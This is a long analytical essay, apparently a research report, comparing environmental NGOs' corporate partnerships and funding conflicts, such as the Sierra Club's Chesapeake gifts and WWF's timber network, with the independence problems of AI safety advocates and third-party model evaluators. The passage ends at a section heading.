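# Lessons from Environmental NGO Corporate Partnerships for Independent AI Safety Organizations

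## Industry money in environmental groups and in AI safety groups

Much of what environmental groups do is try to change how companies behave. Since about 1990, many have worked with the companies they want to change, and some have taken money from them. AI safety groups now face the same choice. These groups are separate from AI companies, and they warn the public about AI's risks, test models or press for rules. Many rely on AI companies, or on people who grew rich from them, for money, staff or access to models.

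### From lawsuits to partnerships

In the 1970s the unofficial slogan of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American group that took polluters to court, was "Sue the bastards". In November 1986 its head, Fred Krupp, argued in the Wall Street Journal for a third stage of environmentalism, which would include economic concerns and alliances with former enemies. HuffPost's *Thirty Years of Third-Stage Environmentalism* summarizes his essay, in which the first stage was Theodore Roosevelt's protection of wilderness and the second was the regulation and litigation that followed Rachel Carson's books. The National Wildlife Federation had already set up a council for talks with large companies in 1982, and EDF began to work with McDonald's on packaging waste in November 1990 (Environmental Defense Fund, 2010).

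Other groups refused corporate money. Greenpeace's *Our values* rules out funding from governments, companies and political parties, and commits the group to screening large private donations for anything that could compromise it. Greenpeace will still work with a company that is willing to change. A corporate partner is therefore a company that shares a project with a group, whether or not it funds the group.

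Andrew Hoffman (2009), in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, measured how widely environmental groups were spread between these positions. Hoffman searched for ties to companies on the websites of the 69 American environmental groups with the largest budgets. Twenty-five groups had none. The other 44 had a total of 869 ties to 664 companies. Hoffman then sorted the groups by how central they were in this network and by how many industries they dealt with.

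| Role | Ties to companies | Share of groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | None | 36% | Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth |
| Captive | Edge of the network, few industries | 32% | Bat Conservation International |
| Mediator | Center of the network, many industries | 14% | Environmental Defense Fund, The Nature Conservancy |
| Independent | Edge of the network, many industries | 12% | Rainforest Action Network, Sierra Club |
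| Bridge | Center of the network, few industries | 6% | Rainforest Alliance |

Hoffman's term "Independent" describes a group's position in the network, not its freedom from funders. Groups with corporate ties had average budgets of $24.3 million, compared with $7.6 million for groups without. They were also older and had more members, so the gap does not show that companies made them rich. The groups whose demands cost companies the most were the least likely to partner with them. Only 18% of groups that worked on pollution control had ties to business, compared with 73% of conservation groups.

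### The forms a tie can take

The simplest financial tie is a gift, for which the company receives no goods or services. The recipient may spend an unrestricted gift on anything within its mission but must spend a restricted gift on one specified purpose. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, prefers unrestricted gifts. One of its employees explains in *Regulating Reality* (2025) that the nonprofit treats its primary corporate funding as general support so that funders cannot sway its agenda or particular programs.

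In a sponsorship, a company pays to have its name on an event or program, as when corporations helped fund Earth Day in 1990. A logo licence puts the group's name on a company's product. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, endorsed a line of Clorox cleaning products in return for an undisclosed share of the revenue. A fee buys a service, such as a safety test. In-kind support is help other than money, such as computing credits, model access or staff on loan.

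Groups can also be tied to industry through individuals, by board seats or by shareholder wealth. A board seat gives someone from industry a say in how the group is run. *Green NGOs cannot take big business cash and save planet* (Genevieve LeBaron, The Conversation) cites a BP director who also sat on the board of WWF International. Shareholder wealth means donations from founders, employees or investors whose fortune depends on a company the recipient may criticize. This tie is easy to miss because the company pays nothing and may not know about the donation. It matters a good deal in AI because, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the next wave of safety philanthropy depends on AI companies' stock market listings.

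### Independence and how groups lose it

Independence is a group's freedom to choose its agenda, reach its own findings, publish them and criticize a funder without penalty. A group can lose one of these freedoms and keep the rest.

Save the Children, a charity outside the environmental field, is a well-documented example of a group dropping part of its agenda. In 2010 it was a leader in American campaigns to tax sugary drinks, and a health foundation had granted it $3.5 million for its work on childhood obesity. It also had $5 million from PepsiCo and was seeking a large grant from Coca-Cola. That October it stopped supporting soda taxes. *Save the Children Breaks with Soda Tax Effort* (Neuman, 2010) reports that the charity called the issue too controversial and outside its core work, and said the money had no influence. Both companies said they had not asked for the change. These accounts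 may be true, but the tax campaigns still lost a strong ally, and nobody outside the charity can check the reason.

A Canadian group, Pollution Probe, lost the other three freedoms in a single deal with the grocery chain Loblaws, which offered it a 1% royalty on sales of environmentally friendly products in return for its endorsement. The agreement did not provide for Pollution Probe to test the products, so the group had no secure way to reach its own findings. It also did not provide for publication of any test results. Once the two were working together, Pollution Probe stopped challenging business in public. When Greenpeace attacked the endorsement, nothing in the contract showed that Pollution Probe was still a watchdog. The group later wrote criteria for future endorsements.

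### Co-optation and the case for partnership

Co-optation is the alignment of a group's interests with those of the companies it is meant to influence. Scholars of business ethics trace it to sponsorship, labelling agreements and personal ties. Sponsorship makes a group dependent on revenue it could lose. This dependence can influence the group without any pressure from the sponsor, because its managers learn which subjects cause trouble. The same scholars interpret the Save the Children case this way. A labelling agreement like the one with Loblaws gives the group a stake in the company's sales. Personal ties bring a company's outlook into the group's leadership. The charity Swiss Interchurch Aid put the general director of Nestlé on its board to gain financial expertise and access to business circles. Activists asked how it could then campaign for affordable drinking water.

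On this account, co-optation is not certain, but the risk grows because groups rarely think through the consequences before they sign and rarely write protections into the deal. Donors and charity raters add to the risk by rewarding low overheads and quick, countable results, since a corporate partnership can provide both the money and the results. By Michael Edwards's count in 2008, 22 of 25 joint ventures between American nonprofits and businesses had seen significant conflicts between the mission and the demands of corporate stakeholders. The two that made the most money had strayed furthest from their missions and had cut back on advocacy.

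A company that mainly wants a better reputation will look for an agreeable partner, while one that wants credible advice has some reason to avoid getting too close to its critic. An adviser at Shell once said that the company did not want to get "too pally" with Amnesty International because that would destroy what made Amnesty valuable.

Supporters of partnership answer that a group outside the company never learns how the company works and so cannot change much. Hoffman describes ties as channels that carry ideas into companies as well as influence back out, and considers the Mediators best able to bring about broad change in business. For *Evaluating NGO-Corporate Partnership Effectiveness*, Nichols-Vinueza interviewed 27 staff members of the Environmental Defense Fund and found that partnership gave them contacts in the business units that make the decisions, a role in setting companies'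 targets, and a chance to persuade those companies to lobby Congress for new laws. About 90% of Walmart's environmental footprint lies outside its own operations, so a group that changes what Walmart requests from its suppliers can reach many other firms.

Partnership was these people's job, so one would expect them to think well of it. The wider research that Nichols-Vinueza reviews is less favorable, and found that voluntary environmental programs did at best only modestly better than control groups. According to HuffPost, decades of promised "win-win" solutions also did political harm by letting opponents dismiss any rule that cost industry money as old-fashioned. Groups that partner with companies may also depend on the groups that refuse to. Hoffman describes a "radical flank effect", in which confrontational groups make it possible for moderate ones to bring about change.

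The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the benefits come from working with a company, while several of the dangers come from being paid by it. The Environmental Defense Fund replied to LeBaron that it takes no money from the companies it works with. Such a policy removes the sponsor's leverage and the group's financial stake in the company's sales, but personal ties and the wish to keep a partner friendly remain.

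### Advocates, evaluators and certifiers

How money can damage a group depends on the group's job. Advocates try to change laws, opinions or corporate conduct, and money can influence their agenda and make them less willing to criticize. This damage is hard to see because it consists largely of campaigns that never start. In AI, advocates campaign for regulation or warn the public, and people may also suspect that money leads them to raise more alarm. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, objects that allies of one AI company are behind groups that are vocal about AI's harms. Drift, a gradual shift in what a group says or leaves unsaid toward what a funder prefers, could then lead to alarm as easily as silence.

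Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that test an AI company's models or check its safety claims. METR, a nonprofit, does this work, as does Redwood Research when it investigates an incident at an AI company. Because evaluators report facts, their findings and their right to publish matter most. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. Evaluators have had to work with partial information and very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and disputes over publication soon followed. Evaluators can face pressure even when the company doesn't pay them. *Frontier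 AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an auditor may come to feel that future work, or continued access, depends on favorable findings.

A certifier decides whether a product or company meets a standard. The company wants to pass because that helps it sell or satisfy a regulator, and if it can choose its certifier, it can look for a lenient one. Pollution Probe came close to a certifier's role without the testing that might have justified it. AI certifiers, called independent verification organizations, are only now forming. A law California passed in September 2026 lets these organizations earn a state designation but does not require developers to hire one, so a strict certifier could end up without clients. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

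### Where the comparison holds and where it weakens

Environmental groups and AI safety groups are most alike in their funding. In both fields, critics are paid by the companies they criticize or by people whose wealth depends on those companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares the two fields directly. The post traces the funders and former employers behind many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that had called for AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman then asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money stood between them and the evaluators. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy provides a test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. The post documents connections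 and bases its case on structure and public trust, but it does not show that any evaluator changed a finding.

The comparison is weaker on membership. The Environmental Defense Fund has more than 3.5 million members and activists, according to its *Change the story on climate*. Members pay dues and can leave. When Greenpeace moved closer to companies in the mid-1990s, its members and employees objected, its reputation suffered, and in 1995 it returned to confrontation with a raid on the Brent Spar oil installation. Many AI safety groups have few or no members, so no one is in a position to pull them back from companies in this way.

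AI safety groups also have few funders. Stan reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Money from a foundation with no stake in AI companies would remove the most direct conflict, but a group could still hesitate to contradict its main donor. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cautions that AI safety philanthropy is concentrated in the United States and has its own assumptions about what the risks are and when they will arrive.

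The largest difference between environmental and AI safety groups may be the need for access. An environmental group can take water samples downstream from a factory without asking the owner. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), AI developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe too far risk losing access or facing legal threats. Many rigorous audits require more than typing in questions and reading the answers. Refusing corporate money, as Greenpeace does, would therefore protect an AI advocate's independence much better than an AI evaluator's.

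Staff also move between AI companies, funders and safety groups. Environmental groups also had executives on their boards and hired people from business, so the difference is one of degree, but the AI field is small and people move quickly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from the foundation now named Coefficient Giving to Anthropic within weeks. The head of Guidelight, one of the evaluators in Bak-Coleman's post, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. People who have worked at AI companies often know the most about how to test their models, and many experts in the field own shares in those companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts this, and recommends that the lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else on the team disclose what they own.

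## What happened to advocacy at groups that took industry money

When Save the Children stopped supporting soda taxes, outsiders could not tell whether PepsiCo's money was the reason. Judging such a case requires knowing what the group received, what it said before, during and after the payments, who objected, and what else could have changed its position. Few cases are documented this fully. The Sierra Club's dealings with the gas industry come closest, because some of its memos, its emails to members and several versions of its energy policy are now public.

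### The Sierra Club and Chesapeake Energy

Between 2007 and 2010, the Sierra Club received about $26 million from Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive of Chesapeake Energy, and others connected with the company. Chesapeake was one of the largest American gas producers and relied heavily on hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. The club used the money for Beyond Coal, its campaign to block new coal-fired power plants and close old ones. Members did not learn the source of the money until February 2012, when Time broke the story in *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry*.

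The conflict was easy to overlook because the club and Chesapeake both wanted the country to burn less coal. The club was campaigning against coal, which competed with Chesapeake's natural gas. A company spokesman told Time that the two had shared an interest in a clean energy future "based on the expanded use of natural gas". An AI safety group could face the same conflict if people with a stake in one AI company paid it to campaign for a rule that mostly burdened that company's rivals.

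The Sierra Club had a written position on gas before the gifts began. Its 2006 policy sorted fuels into four classes, according to *The New New Sierra Club Energy Policy* (Robertson, 2013). The club classed existing gas fields as "transitional", meaning it would tolerate them for now as part of a plan that was acceptable overall. It opposed new oil and gas production, which it put in the lowest class with coal and nuclear power.

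In early 2008, while the club was receiving the gifts, its executive director, Carl Pope, told the trade magazine Oil and Gas Investor that natural gas was "at the top" among the fossil fuels. He favored using new technology to produce more of it in places that companies had already developed. The magazine announced that the club now supported the industry. The club's press secretary replied in a memo, which the magazine published, that the policy had not changed and that the club still opposed new conventional gas fields.

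In the autumn of 2009, the national club proposed changing its policy to accept gas from shale and tight sandstone as a transitional fuel, provided that producers followed best practices. In October, the club's New York chapter wrote to warn other chapters that this would be a major departure from the 2006 policy. Meanwhile, Pope was traveling the country to promote gas, sometimes with McClendon. Casselman (2009), in *Sierra Club's Pro-Gas Dilemma*, called the national club one of the fuel's biggest boosters.

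The New York chapter had by then decided that no amount of regulation could make fracking safe and passed a resolution calling for a ban. Burger, in *Fracking*, recalls that the national club called the resolution inconsistent with its policy, and that the chapter's representatives "were told not to speak publicly" about it. In November the chapter sent a delegation to San Francisco to meet national board members. Most of the board members knew very little about fracking, and the few who knew more insisted that the country needed gas as a "bridge fuel". Burger co-chaired the chapter's task force on gas drilling and wrote after the gifts had come to light, so this is one side's account.

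Michael Brune succeeded Pope in March 2010 and met delegates from New York and Pennsylvania within two days. In *Natural Gas Initiative*, Brune (2010) told staff and volunteers on June 1 that gas would remain part of the transition away from coal, but announced a campaign to regulate it strictly. In August he advised the board to end the gifts, writing that their "size and secrecy" had kept the club from being candid with its supporters. The board agreed, gave up another $30 million that Chesapeake had promised verbally, and stopped taking money from fossil fuel companies and their executives. Brune put the lost money at a quarter of a year's budget. Barringer (2012) reports in *Answering For Taking a Driller's Cash* that income from dues and donations had already fallen from $56 million to $39 million the year before, during the recession.

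The club told its members none of this for another year and a half. In May 2011 Lisa Wright, who had been on the executive committee of a local branch in upstate New York, resigned over the club's stance on shale gas. Brune wrote back that "we do not receive any money" from McClendon or Chesapeake. This was literally true, because the club was no longer taking their money, but Wright later called it misleading. Brune gave two West Virginia activists much the same answer in the week the story broke, according to CounterPunch (2012). The next month the writer Sandra Steingraber, whom the club's magazine had once called "the new Rachel Carson", broke with the club in an open letter that Common Dreams (2012) published. She asked whether the club, "freed from the silence that money bought", would now support a ban in New York.

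The Sierra Club's position on gas hardened slowly. By Burger's account, the word "bridge" disappeared from its energy policy soon after Brune arrived, but in September 2010 the board's chairman, Robin Mann, still called gas a "flawed but necessary transition fuel". In August 2011 the board adopted the goal of using "as little natural gas as possible", as E Magazine's *All Out of Love For Natural Gas* reported. But a 2011 draft of the club's *Energy Resources Policy* covered gas in a section on the transition and did not put new gas production back on the list of resources the club opposed. On paper, the club was then more tolerant of new drilling than it had been before it took any money from Chesapeake. By 2013 its campaign director told the Senate that no "best practices" could fully deal with the damage (Nardone 2013, *Shale Development*). The club came to oppose all fracking, and in January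 2016 its board also came out against new gas-fired power plants.

### Did the money change the club's position?

Brune told Time that the gifts came with no strings attached and did not push the club to promote gas. In the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, he adds that the board had judged, from the best science of the time, that gas might be needed to help replace coal. The club's 2006 policy partly supports this defence, since it shows that the club tolerated gas from existing fields before the money came. But the club also opposed new gas production, and its leaders proposed dropping that opposition while the money was arriving. The club's earlier tolerance of gas does not explain that proposal.

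Factors other than industry money could explain the Sierra Club's support for gas. In early 2008 the club still expected American gas production to peak soon. The shale boom then made it possible to replace far more coal with domestic gas than anyone had planned for in 2006. Many environmentalists also underestimated the harm from gas. Bruce Hamilton, the club's deputy executive director, told E Magazine that the idea of gas as a bridge fuel had depended on outdated figures for greenhouse gas emissions. A column by the club's New York chapter noted that Bill McKibben, a climate writer who later campaigned against fracking, had also admitted misjudging gas.

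The best evidence against Chesapeake's money as the cause of the Sierra Club's position is that similar groups without that money took much the same position. According to Casselman, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), another large American group, also backed gas as a bridge fuel. Both became more cautious at about the same time as the Sierra Club, as local opposition to drilling grew. *Corporate ties bedevil green groups* (Gunther, 2008) had reported the year before that neither group generally took corporate money. The comparison is imperfect, because a policy against corporate gifts may not cover personal gifts from an executive, and much of the Sierra Club's money came from McClendon.

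The money did not stop the new director, Brune, from taking a harder line. He announced the campaign for strict regulation about ten weeks before recommending an end to the gifts, while another $30 million was on offer. It is unclear whether Pope would have done the same.

Money may better explain how eagerly the national club promoted gas and how it treated members who disagreed. Its demand that chapters stay in line was probably older than the gifts, since Robertson wrote that the national club was "cracking the whip" to make chapters comply with the 2006 policy. But that policy opposed new gas production, and the New York chapter, which had to keep quiet, was arguably closer to it than Pope was.

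The secrecy did damage whether or not the money had any influence. Members who disagreed with Pope about gas could not take the gifts into account, and once they learned of the gifts, they had little reason to believe his support had been sincere. Ken Cook, the head of the Environmental Working Group, told Barringer that his group had disclosed money from trial lawyers for its asbestos research, even though disclosure made the research less newsworthy.

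### The Sierra Club and Clorox

In December 2007, the Sierra Club's board agreed to license the club's logo to Clorox for its Green Works cleaners. Members knew about the deal from the start but not the fee, which turned out to be $1.3 million over four years. A member quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Sierra Club feeling heat over Clorox partnership* said the club had been fighting Clorox for decades. Michael Brune ended the arrangement after he became the club's executive director.

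The club's committee for examining such deals studied the Clorox proposal and rejected it, but the board overruled the committee, according to PR Watch's *Sierra Club Bleaches Dissent on Clorox Deal*. Chapters in Michigan, New York, Florida, New Jersey and Tennessee criticized the agreement, and some members in northern Michigan resigned, according to *Sierra Club, Clorox Deal Sparks Feud*.

The Sierra Club's Florida chapter, which had 35,000 members, condemned the club's deal with Clorox in January 2008. In March the national board removed the chapter's leaders and suspended the chapter for four years. Grist noted that the club had never done this to a state chapter in its 116-year history. A club spokesman said in *Sierra Club expels Florida chapter amid 'sell-out'* that the suspension was "completely unrelated" to the complaints about Clorox. The activists say they learned of their coming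 removal on the same weekend as their vote on the deal. If both statements are true, the board had probably begun to act before the vote, but it could already have known the leaders' views on the deal.

The club's spokesman argued that green cleaners from smaller companies cost more and were harder to find, and that the aim was to make such products popular with Walmart shoppers. This is a good reason to recommend Green Works but a weaker one to take a share of the sales, since the club could have recommended the products without being paid. Jeff Hollender, who ran a competing company and was on Greenpeace's board, told Gunther that a group making such a deal owed the public "complete transparency" about the money.

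The critics objected to the endorsement and to the way the board had forced it through. They did not name any campaign against Clorox or its chemicals that the club dropped in return. The best-documented harm was therefore to the club's governance, because the board overrode its only body for checking corporate deals.

### The Nature Conservancy and Conservation International

Much less is on record about BP's relationship with The Nature Conservancy, an American land conservation group. Writing in The Conversation, LeBaron reports that the conservancy accepted millions of dollars from BP and worked with the company to "ensure their oil exploration efforts in the West are done sustainably". The conservancy's justification has some force, because a company that holds drilling rights will probably use them with or without a conservation group's advice. The conservancy also had partnerships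 with Shell and the chemical company Monsanto.

LeBaron argues that partnerships of this kind produce small improvements that help to legitimize business as usual, while consumption and the power of oil companies continue to grow. LeBaron does not argue that BP made the conservancy change a particular position. The broader argument may be right, but it is about the whole movement, and the history of one partnership can't confirm it. A researcher looking for an effect on the conservancy's advocacy would have to compare what it said about drilling before and after BP's first gift.

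Gunther describes the ties between Conservation International, which works to protect biodiversity, and the bottled-water company Fiji Water. Fiji Water paid the group an undisclosed sum for joint work on forests. The company's co-owner, Stewart Resnick, sat on the group's board and also gave it money. When the company announced an environmental program in 2008, the head of Conservation International, Peter Seligmann, praised it in the company's press release. Activists who oppose bottled water altogether said such partnerships gave the industry good publicity and drew attention away from their concerns.

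Glenn Prickett, a senior vice president of Conservation International, replied that Fiji was going to export something, and that water was better than logs. He also said that some companies respond better to praise than to criticism, and asked critics to judge the group by its results. These included commitments from Starbucks, Dell and Marriott to preserve tropical forests, and work with Walmart on more responsible gold and silver mining. Gunther, who disclosed being married to a senior manager at Greenpeace, does not report that Conservation International had ever opposed bottled water, so Fiji Water may have picked a group that already did not object to its business.

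Companies provided about 5% of Conservation International's $176.6 million in revenue in 2007, which suggests that the group could have survived without any one of them. But that share is a poor measure of Fiji Water's influence because it excludes Resnick's board seat and, presumably, Resnick's personal donations.

The National Audubon Society, which protects birds, provides a contrast. Between 2004 and 2006 it took $2.1 million from Monsanto for work to protect waterfowl near farms that use pesticides. Its president, David Yarnold, told Barringer that it had resisted requests to endorse genetically modified crops. Yarnold was defending his own organization and did not say who had made the requests. If his account is accurate, a group can take a company's money and still refuse to endorse its products, though it should expect requests to do so.

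### WWF's corporate program

WWF, the international conservation group, has taken corporate money more openly than the Sierra Club did. Companies supplied about 11% of its worldwide funding in 2011, according to Reuters Events, but the share is hard to measure. WWF's American branch reported that corporate contributions made up 5% of its revenue in 2010. The figure could be as high as 41% if one adds donated goods and services, foundation grants and transfers from other parts of WWF, some of which also originated with companies.

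The most detailed dispute concerned the Global Forest and Trade Network, through which WWF encourages timber companies to clean up their supply. In 2011 the network had more than 270 members and covered 18% of the world's traded forest products. The campaign group Global Witness investigated it and found lax monitoring and undemanding rules. New members that traded timber had five years to stop handling illegal wood, and members that logged forests had ten years to get them certified. About 45% of members published nothing about their participation except their names.

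These rules were looser than the original plan. Tom Picken, who wrote the Global Witness report, said that in 1991 WWF planned to phase out all timber from unsustainable sources by 1995. Members missed that deadline and its extension to 2000, so WWF settled for moving companies toward certification. Jewson, a British building supplier, was still selling illegal Malaysian timber ten years after it joined. Ta Ann, a Malaysian logging company that joined in 2009, cleared rainforest in an area that WWF was raising money to protect.

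Corporate donations made up 18% of the network's $7 million budget, and membership fees another 14%. WWF hoped that the network would eventually pay for itself. A program that depends on its members' fees has a reason not to expel them, which could explain why the deadlines kept moving. But the first deadline may have been unrealistic, and WWF did not have enough staff to inspect every company. The average fee was only about $3,500 a year, so losing a few members would have cost little. WWF may have cared more about how many companies it could say had joined than about their fees.

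WWF answered that Global Witness had picked the worst cases and ignored members that had improved, though it agreed to an outside review. Dax Lovegrove, who ran corporate partnerships at WWF's British branch, considered it a success that about 300 companies had signed up for more responsible timber management. Scott Poynton of The Forest Trust, a charity that also works with timber companies, said members used the network to avoid stricter programs because they could tell people they were "working with the Panda". Poynton's group competed with WWF for funding, but if his complaint is fair, the network weakened other groups' bargaining power as well as WWF's.

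WWF did not accept every company, and it could criticize its partners. Lovegrove said WWF did not work with oil and gas companies because it disagreed with them about the future of energy. When Sky, a British broadcaster raising money for WWF's rainforest work, ran advertisements for a paper company that rainforest campaigners shunned, Lovegrove said he was "deeply disappointed" and asked Sky to stop. Suzanne Apple of WWF's American branch told Gunther good relationships sometimes let WWF push companies harder. The timber network is hard to reconcile with that claim, because WWF asked less of those companies the longer it worked with them.

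### A possible counter-case in Pakistan

At least one study that looked for mission drift at a group close to companies concluded that the group's staff had avoided it. In *Reconceptualizing Accountability in NGO-Corporate Partnerships*, Ghafran and Yasmin followed the Pakistan office of an international environmental group, which they call CENGO to protect its identity, from 2018 to 2022. They interviewed 25 people, including staff, advisers and corporate partners, visited projects and read the group's reports.

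Ghafran and Yasmin credit a "professionalism logic", meaning that staff trusted their own expertise and held to set standards. In practice, CENGO checked a company's background before working with it and turned away companies that seemed to want only a better reputation. It let a partner use its logo only after the partner had taken specific conservation measures. Each project had a plan that tied its activities to environmental goals, and outside auditors reviewed the results. CENGO also published reports on which companies had worked with it and how much they had paid. Staff were also committed to the communities that companies affected, which gave them another standard to meet.

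The details are less reassuring than the conclusion. More than 130 organizations had joined CENGO's program for greener workplaces. A company in the program chose what to measure, such as paper or water, and CENGO proposed a target, such as a 2% reduction in six months. If the company thought this was too hard, CENGO lowered the target. Some partners preferred social projects to conservation, so CENGO asked them to support those instead. CENGO's chief executive wanted partnerships that transformed companies, but CENGO mostly got small changes.

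Ghafran and Yasmin acknowledge that the workplace targets could be a sign of capture or simple pragmatism. CENGO's staff saw them as pragmatic, but most of the evidence comes from people who had a stake in the partnerships. Ghafran and Yasmin also note that a group's employees may not recognize co-optation when it happens. Some partnerships were already nine or ten years old, so the study could not compare CENGO before and after they began. Ghafran and Yasmin say the safeguards worked on individual projects but had an unclear effect on the group's overall direction.

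CENGO is therefore decent evidence that staff can use professional rules to keep their work on individual projects honest, but weak evidence that a group can take corporate money without changing what it asks for. At least one company decided each year whether to renew its funding based on the previous year's results, and a group funded this way has a reason to choose goals it knows the company will accept.

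### What a case history can prove

A case history can prove that something happened, and sometimes how. The Sierra Club's board chairman wrote that there could be "no question of our independence" if the club was to press for strict rules on gas, which is good evidence that the board saw the gifts as a problem. Other groups can watch for specific events like the overruled committee and the slipping timber deadlines. A single case can also refute a sweeping claim. The Sierra Club began its campaign for strict regulation while Chesapeake's offer was still open, so industry money does not always keep a group quiet.

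A case history can't separate the effect of the money from the effects of other events at the time. The Sierra Club received its gifts during the shale boom, a recession and the last years of a director who seems to have believed in gas. The gifts ended in the same year that a director from a more confrontational group took over. Any of these could have changed the club's position.

Donors also choose whom to fund. McClendon gave to a club that was already fighting coal, and Fiji Water worked with a group that was not fighting bottled water. Chesapeake's $26 million strengthened the club's national leadership, which favored gas, while the New York chapter had to fight fracking without such help. Donors can shift a movement's overall message by funding groups that already agree with them, even if everyone in the movement remains sincere and no one changes their mind.

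These cases also cannot show how often money changes advocacy, because they are known through something going wrong in public. The Chesapeake gifts came out after a source tipped off a reporter, who kept asking questions until the club decided to give the story to Time. The record omits secret gifts that never leaked, which makes industry money look safer than it is. It also omits many quiet partnerships that did no harm, which makes the money look more dangerous, and nobody knows which omission is larger. Finding out would require following many groups, with and without corporate money, whether or not they had ever caused a scandal.

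## What large studies of donations and partnerships found

Four large studies come closer to measuring the effects of corporate gifts and partnerships than any case history can. One covers gifts from corporate foundations to nonprofits of every kind. The other three cover environmental groups that worked with companies. Some of these groups, such as the Environmental Defense Fund, say they take no money from their corporate partners.

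### Corporate gifts and comments on federal rules

When an American federal agency plans a new rule, it must publish a draft, let anyone comment on it and consider the comments before finalizing it. It then publishes a discussion of how it dealt with the comments. Officials usually know less about an industry than the companies in it, so they give weight to agreement between people with different interests. If a bank and a charity for poor borrowers both object to a rule, the objection looks stronger than if it came from the bank alone. It would look weaker if officials knew that the bank funded the charity, but they rarely know about such funding.

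Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, measured how often this happens. They identified 532 companies with charitable foundations that had been in the Fortune 500 or the S&P 500, two lists of large American firms. These foundations file tax forms that list every grant above $5,000. The researchers matched the names on those forms to the names on nearly a million comments that organizations had posted on the government's website between 2003 and 2016. About 11,000 nonprofits had both received a grant and commented on at least one rule.

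The researchers then tested whether a company and a nonprofit were more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before. Simply comparing pairs with and without donations would be misleading, because a drug company's foundation tends to give to medical charities, and both would comment on health rules anyway. So Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself from year to year, using a fixed effect for each pair to remove its average behavior over the whole period. If a drug company and a medical charity comment on the same rules equally often with and without a recent gift, they add nothing to the estimated effect.

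The estimate gets much smaller as the comparison gets stricter. The table below shows how many more pairs per 100,000 commented on the same rule in a given year after a recent gift than without one.

| What the comparison accounts for | Extra pairs per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Differences between years | 1,167 |
| Years, and how active each company and nonprofit is on average | 727 |
| Years, and how often each pair usually comments on the same rules | 133 |
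| All of these, and changes in each company's and nonprofit's activity | 80 |

On average, 175 out of every 100,000 possible pairs comment on the same rule in a given year. In the estimate Bertrand and colleagues prefer and use for their main result, a recent gift adds 133 pairs, an increase of 76%. In their strictest comparison, it adds 80, or 46%.

The 76% increase is relative to an average of 175 in 100,000 across every possible pairing of a company with a nonprofit, most of which have no interests in common. Pairs with a recent gift comment together at a rate of roughly 1,340 in 100,000. Without the gift, the same pairs would have commented together at a rate of about 1,200, so for them the increase is closer to 11%. About nine-tenths of the raw gap between these pairs and the average comes from which companies give to which nonprofits, and the remaining tenth follows the timing of the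 gifts.

This method can also miss influence. If a company gives every year and the nonprofit adapted to it long ago, researchers have no year without a gift for comparison, so the nonprofit's loyalty looks like a permanent feature of the pair rather than an effect of the donations.

The timing suggests that the gifts matter. If a company and a nonprofit had become interested in the same subject at the same time, gifts made the year after a comment should predict it about as well as gifts made before. In the strictest comparison, later gifts did not predict comments. But large companies have staff in Washington who follow the agencies daily, so a company could anticipate a rule and give money to its allies in advance.

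About 10% of the average company's comments were accompanied by a comment on the same rule from a nonprofit it had recently funded. On the rules that agencies class as significant, often because they would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, agencies received three comments from nonprofits with a financial tie to a commenting company for every five comments from companies. The companies' foundations gave about $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as the companies. That is nearly half of what the companies spent on lobbying the same agencies, although many of these gifts surely had nothing to do with regulation.

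### Closer wording and the agencies' response

Commenters on the same rule may disagree about it, so Bertrand and colleagues also compared the texts of the comments. Their software turned each comment into a list of numbers describing its vocabulary and gave more weight to words that few other comments used. Two comments counted as similar if they used the same distinctive words in similar proportions.

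Nonprofits that had recently received a gift wrote comments slightly more like their donor's. The difference was 4.7% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much similarity varies between pairs of comments. Comparing the same nonprofit and donor with and without a recent gift gave a similarly small difference of 6.1%, which is statistically significant only by a loose standard.

Because comments can use similar words to argue opposite positions, the researchers also measured how negative each comment was by counting words from a standard list. Recipients' comments were neither closer to the donor's in tone nor further from it than other nonprofits' comments were. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that recipients were not using a donor's vocabulary to argue against the donor. However, if gifts often reversed a nonprofit's position, we would expect its tone to move toward the donor's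 as well. The result is therefore evidence against such a change, but only weak evidence, because counting negative words is a crude way to detect a position.

One of their examples shows why such a match is hard to interpret. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to make housing and credit affordable for poor families and minorities. The next year, both commented on a rule that would have made lenders keep part of the risk on many mortgages, and both objected that its standards for a safe mortgage would shut out borrowers who could not afford a large down payment. The bank had an obvious interest in a weaker rule, but a group that wants poor families to own homes could have reached the same view without the donation. The researchers say they do not mean to accuse either of deception.

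Bertrand and colleagues tested whether such support helps a company by comparing companies that had commented on the same rule. When a nonprofit that the company had recently funded also commented, the agency's published discussion was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company 33% more often. Accounting for the company's spending on lobbyists barely changed these results.

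This is good evidence that such companies get more attention, but weaker evidence that they get the rules they want, because an agency can discuss an argument at length and then reject it. The allies may also not be the reason for the attention, since a company that cares a lot about a rule may both write a more thorough comment and call on more allies. The effects on citations were much smaller, and some were no longer statistically significant, when the researchers included agencies that seldom name anyone.

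### Selecting agreeable groups or changing a group's position

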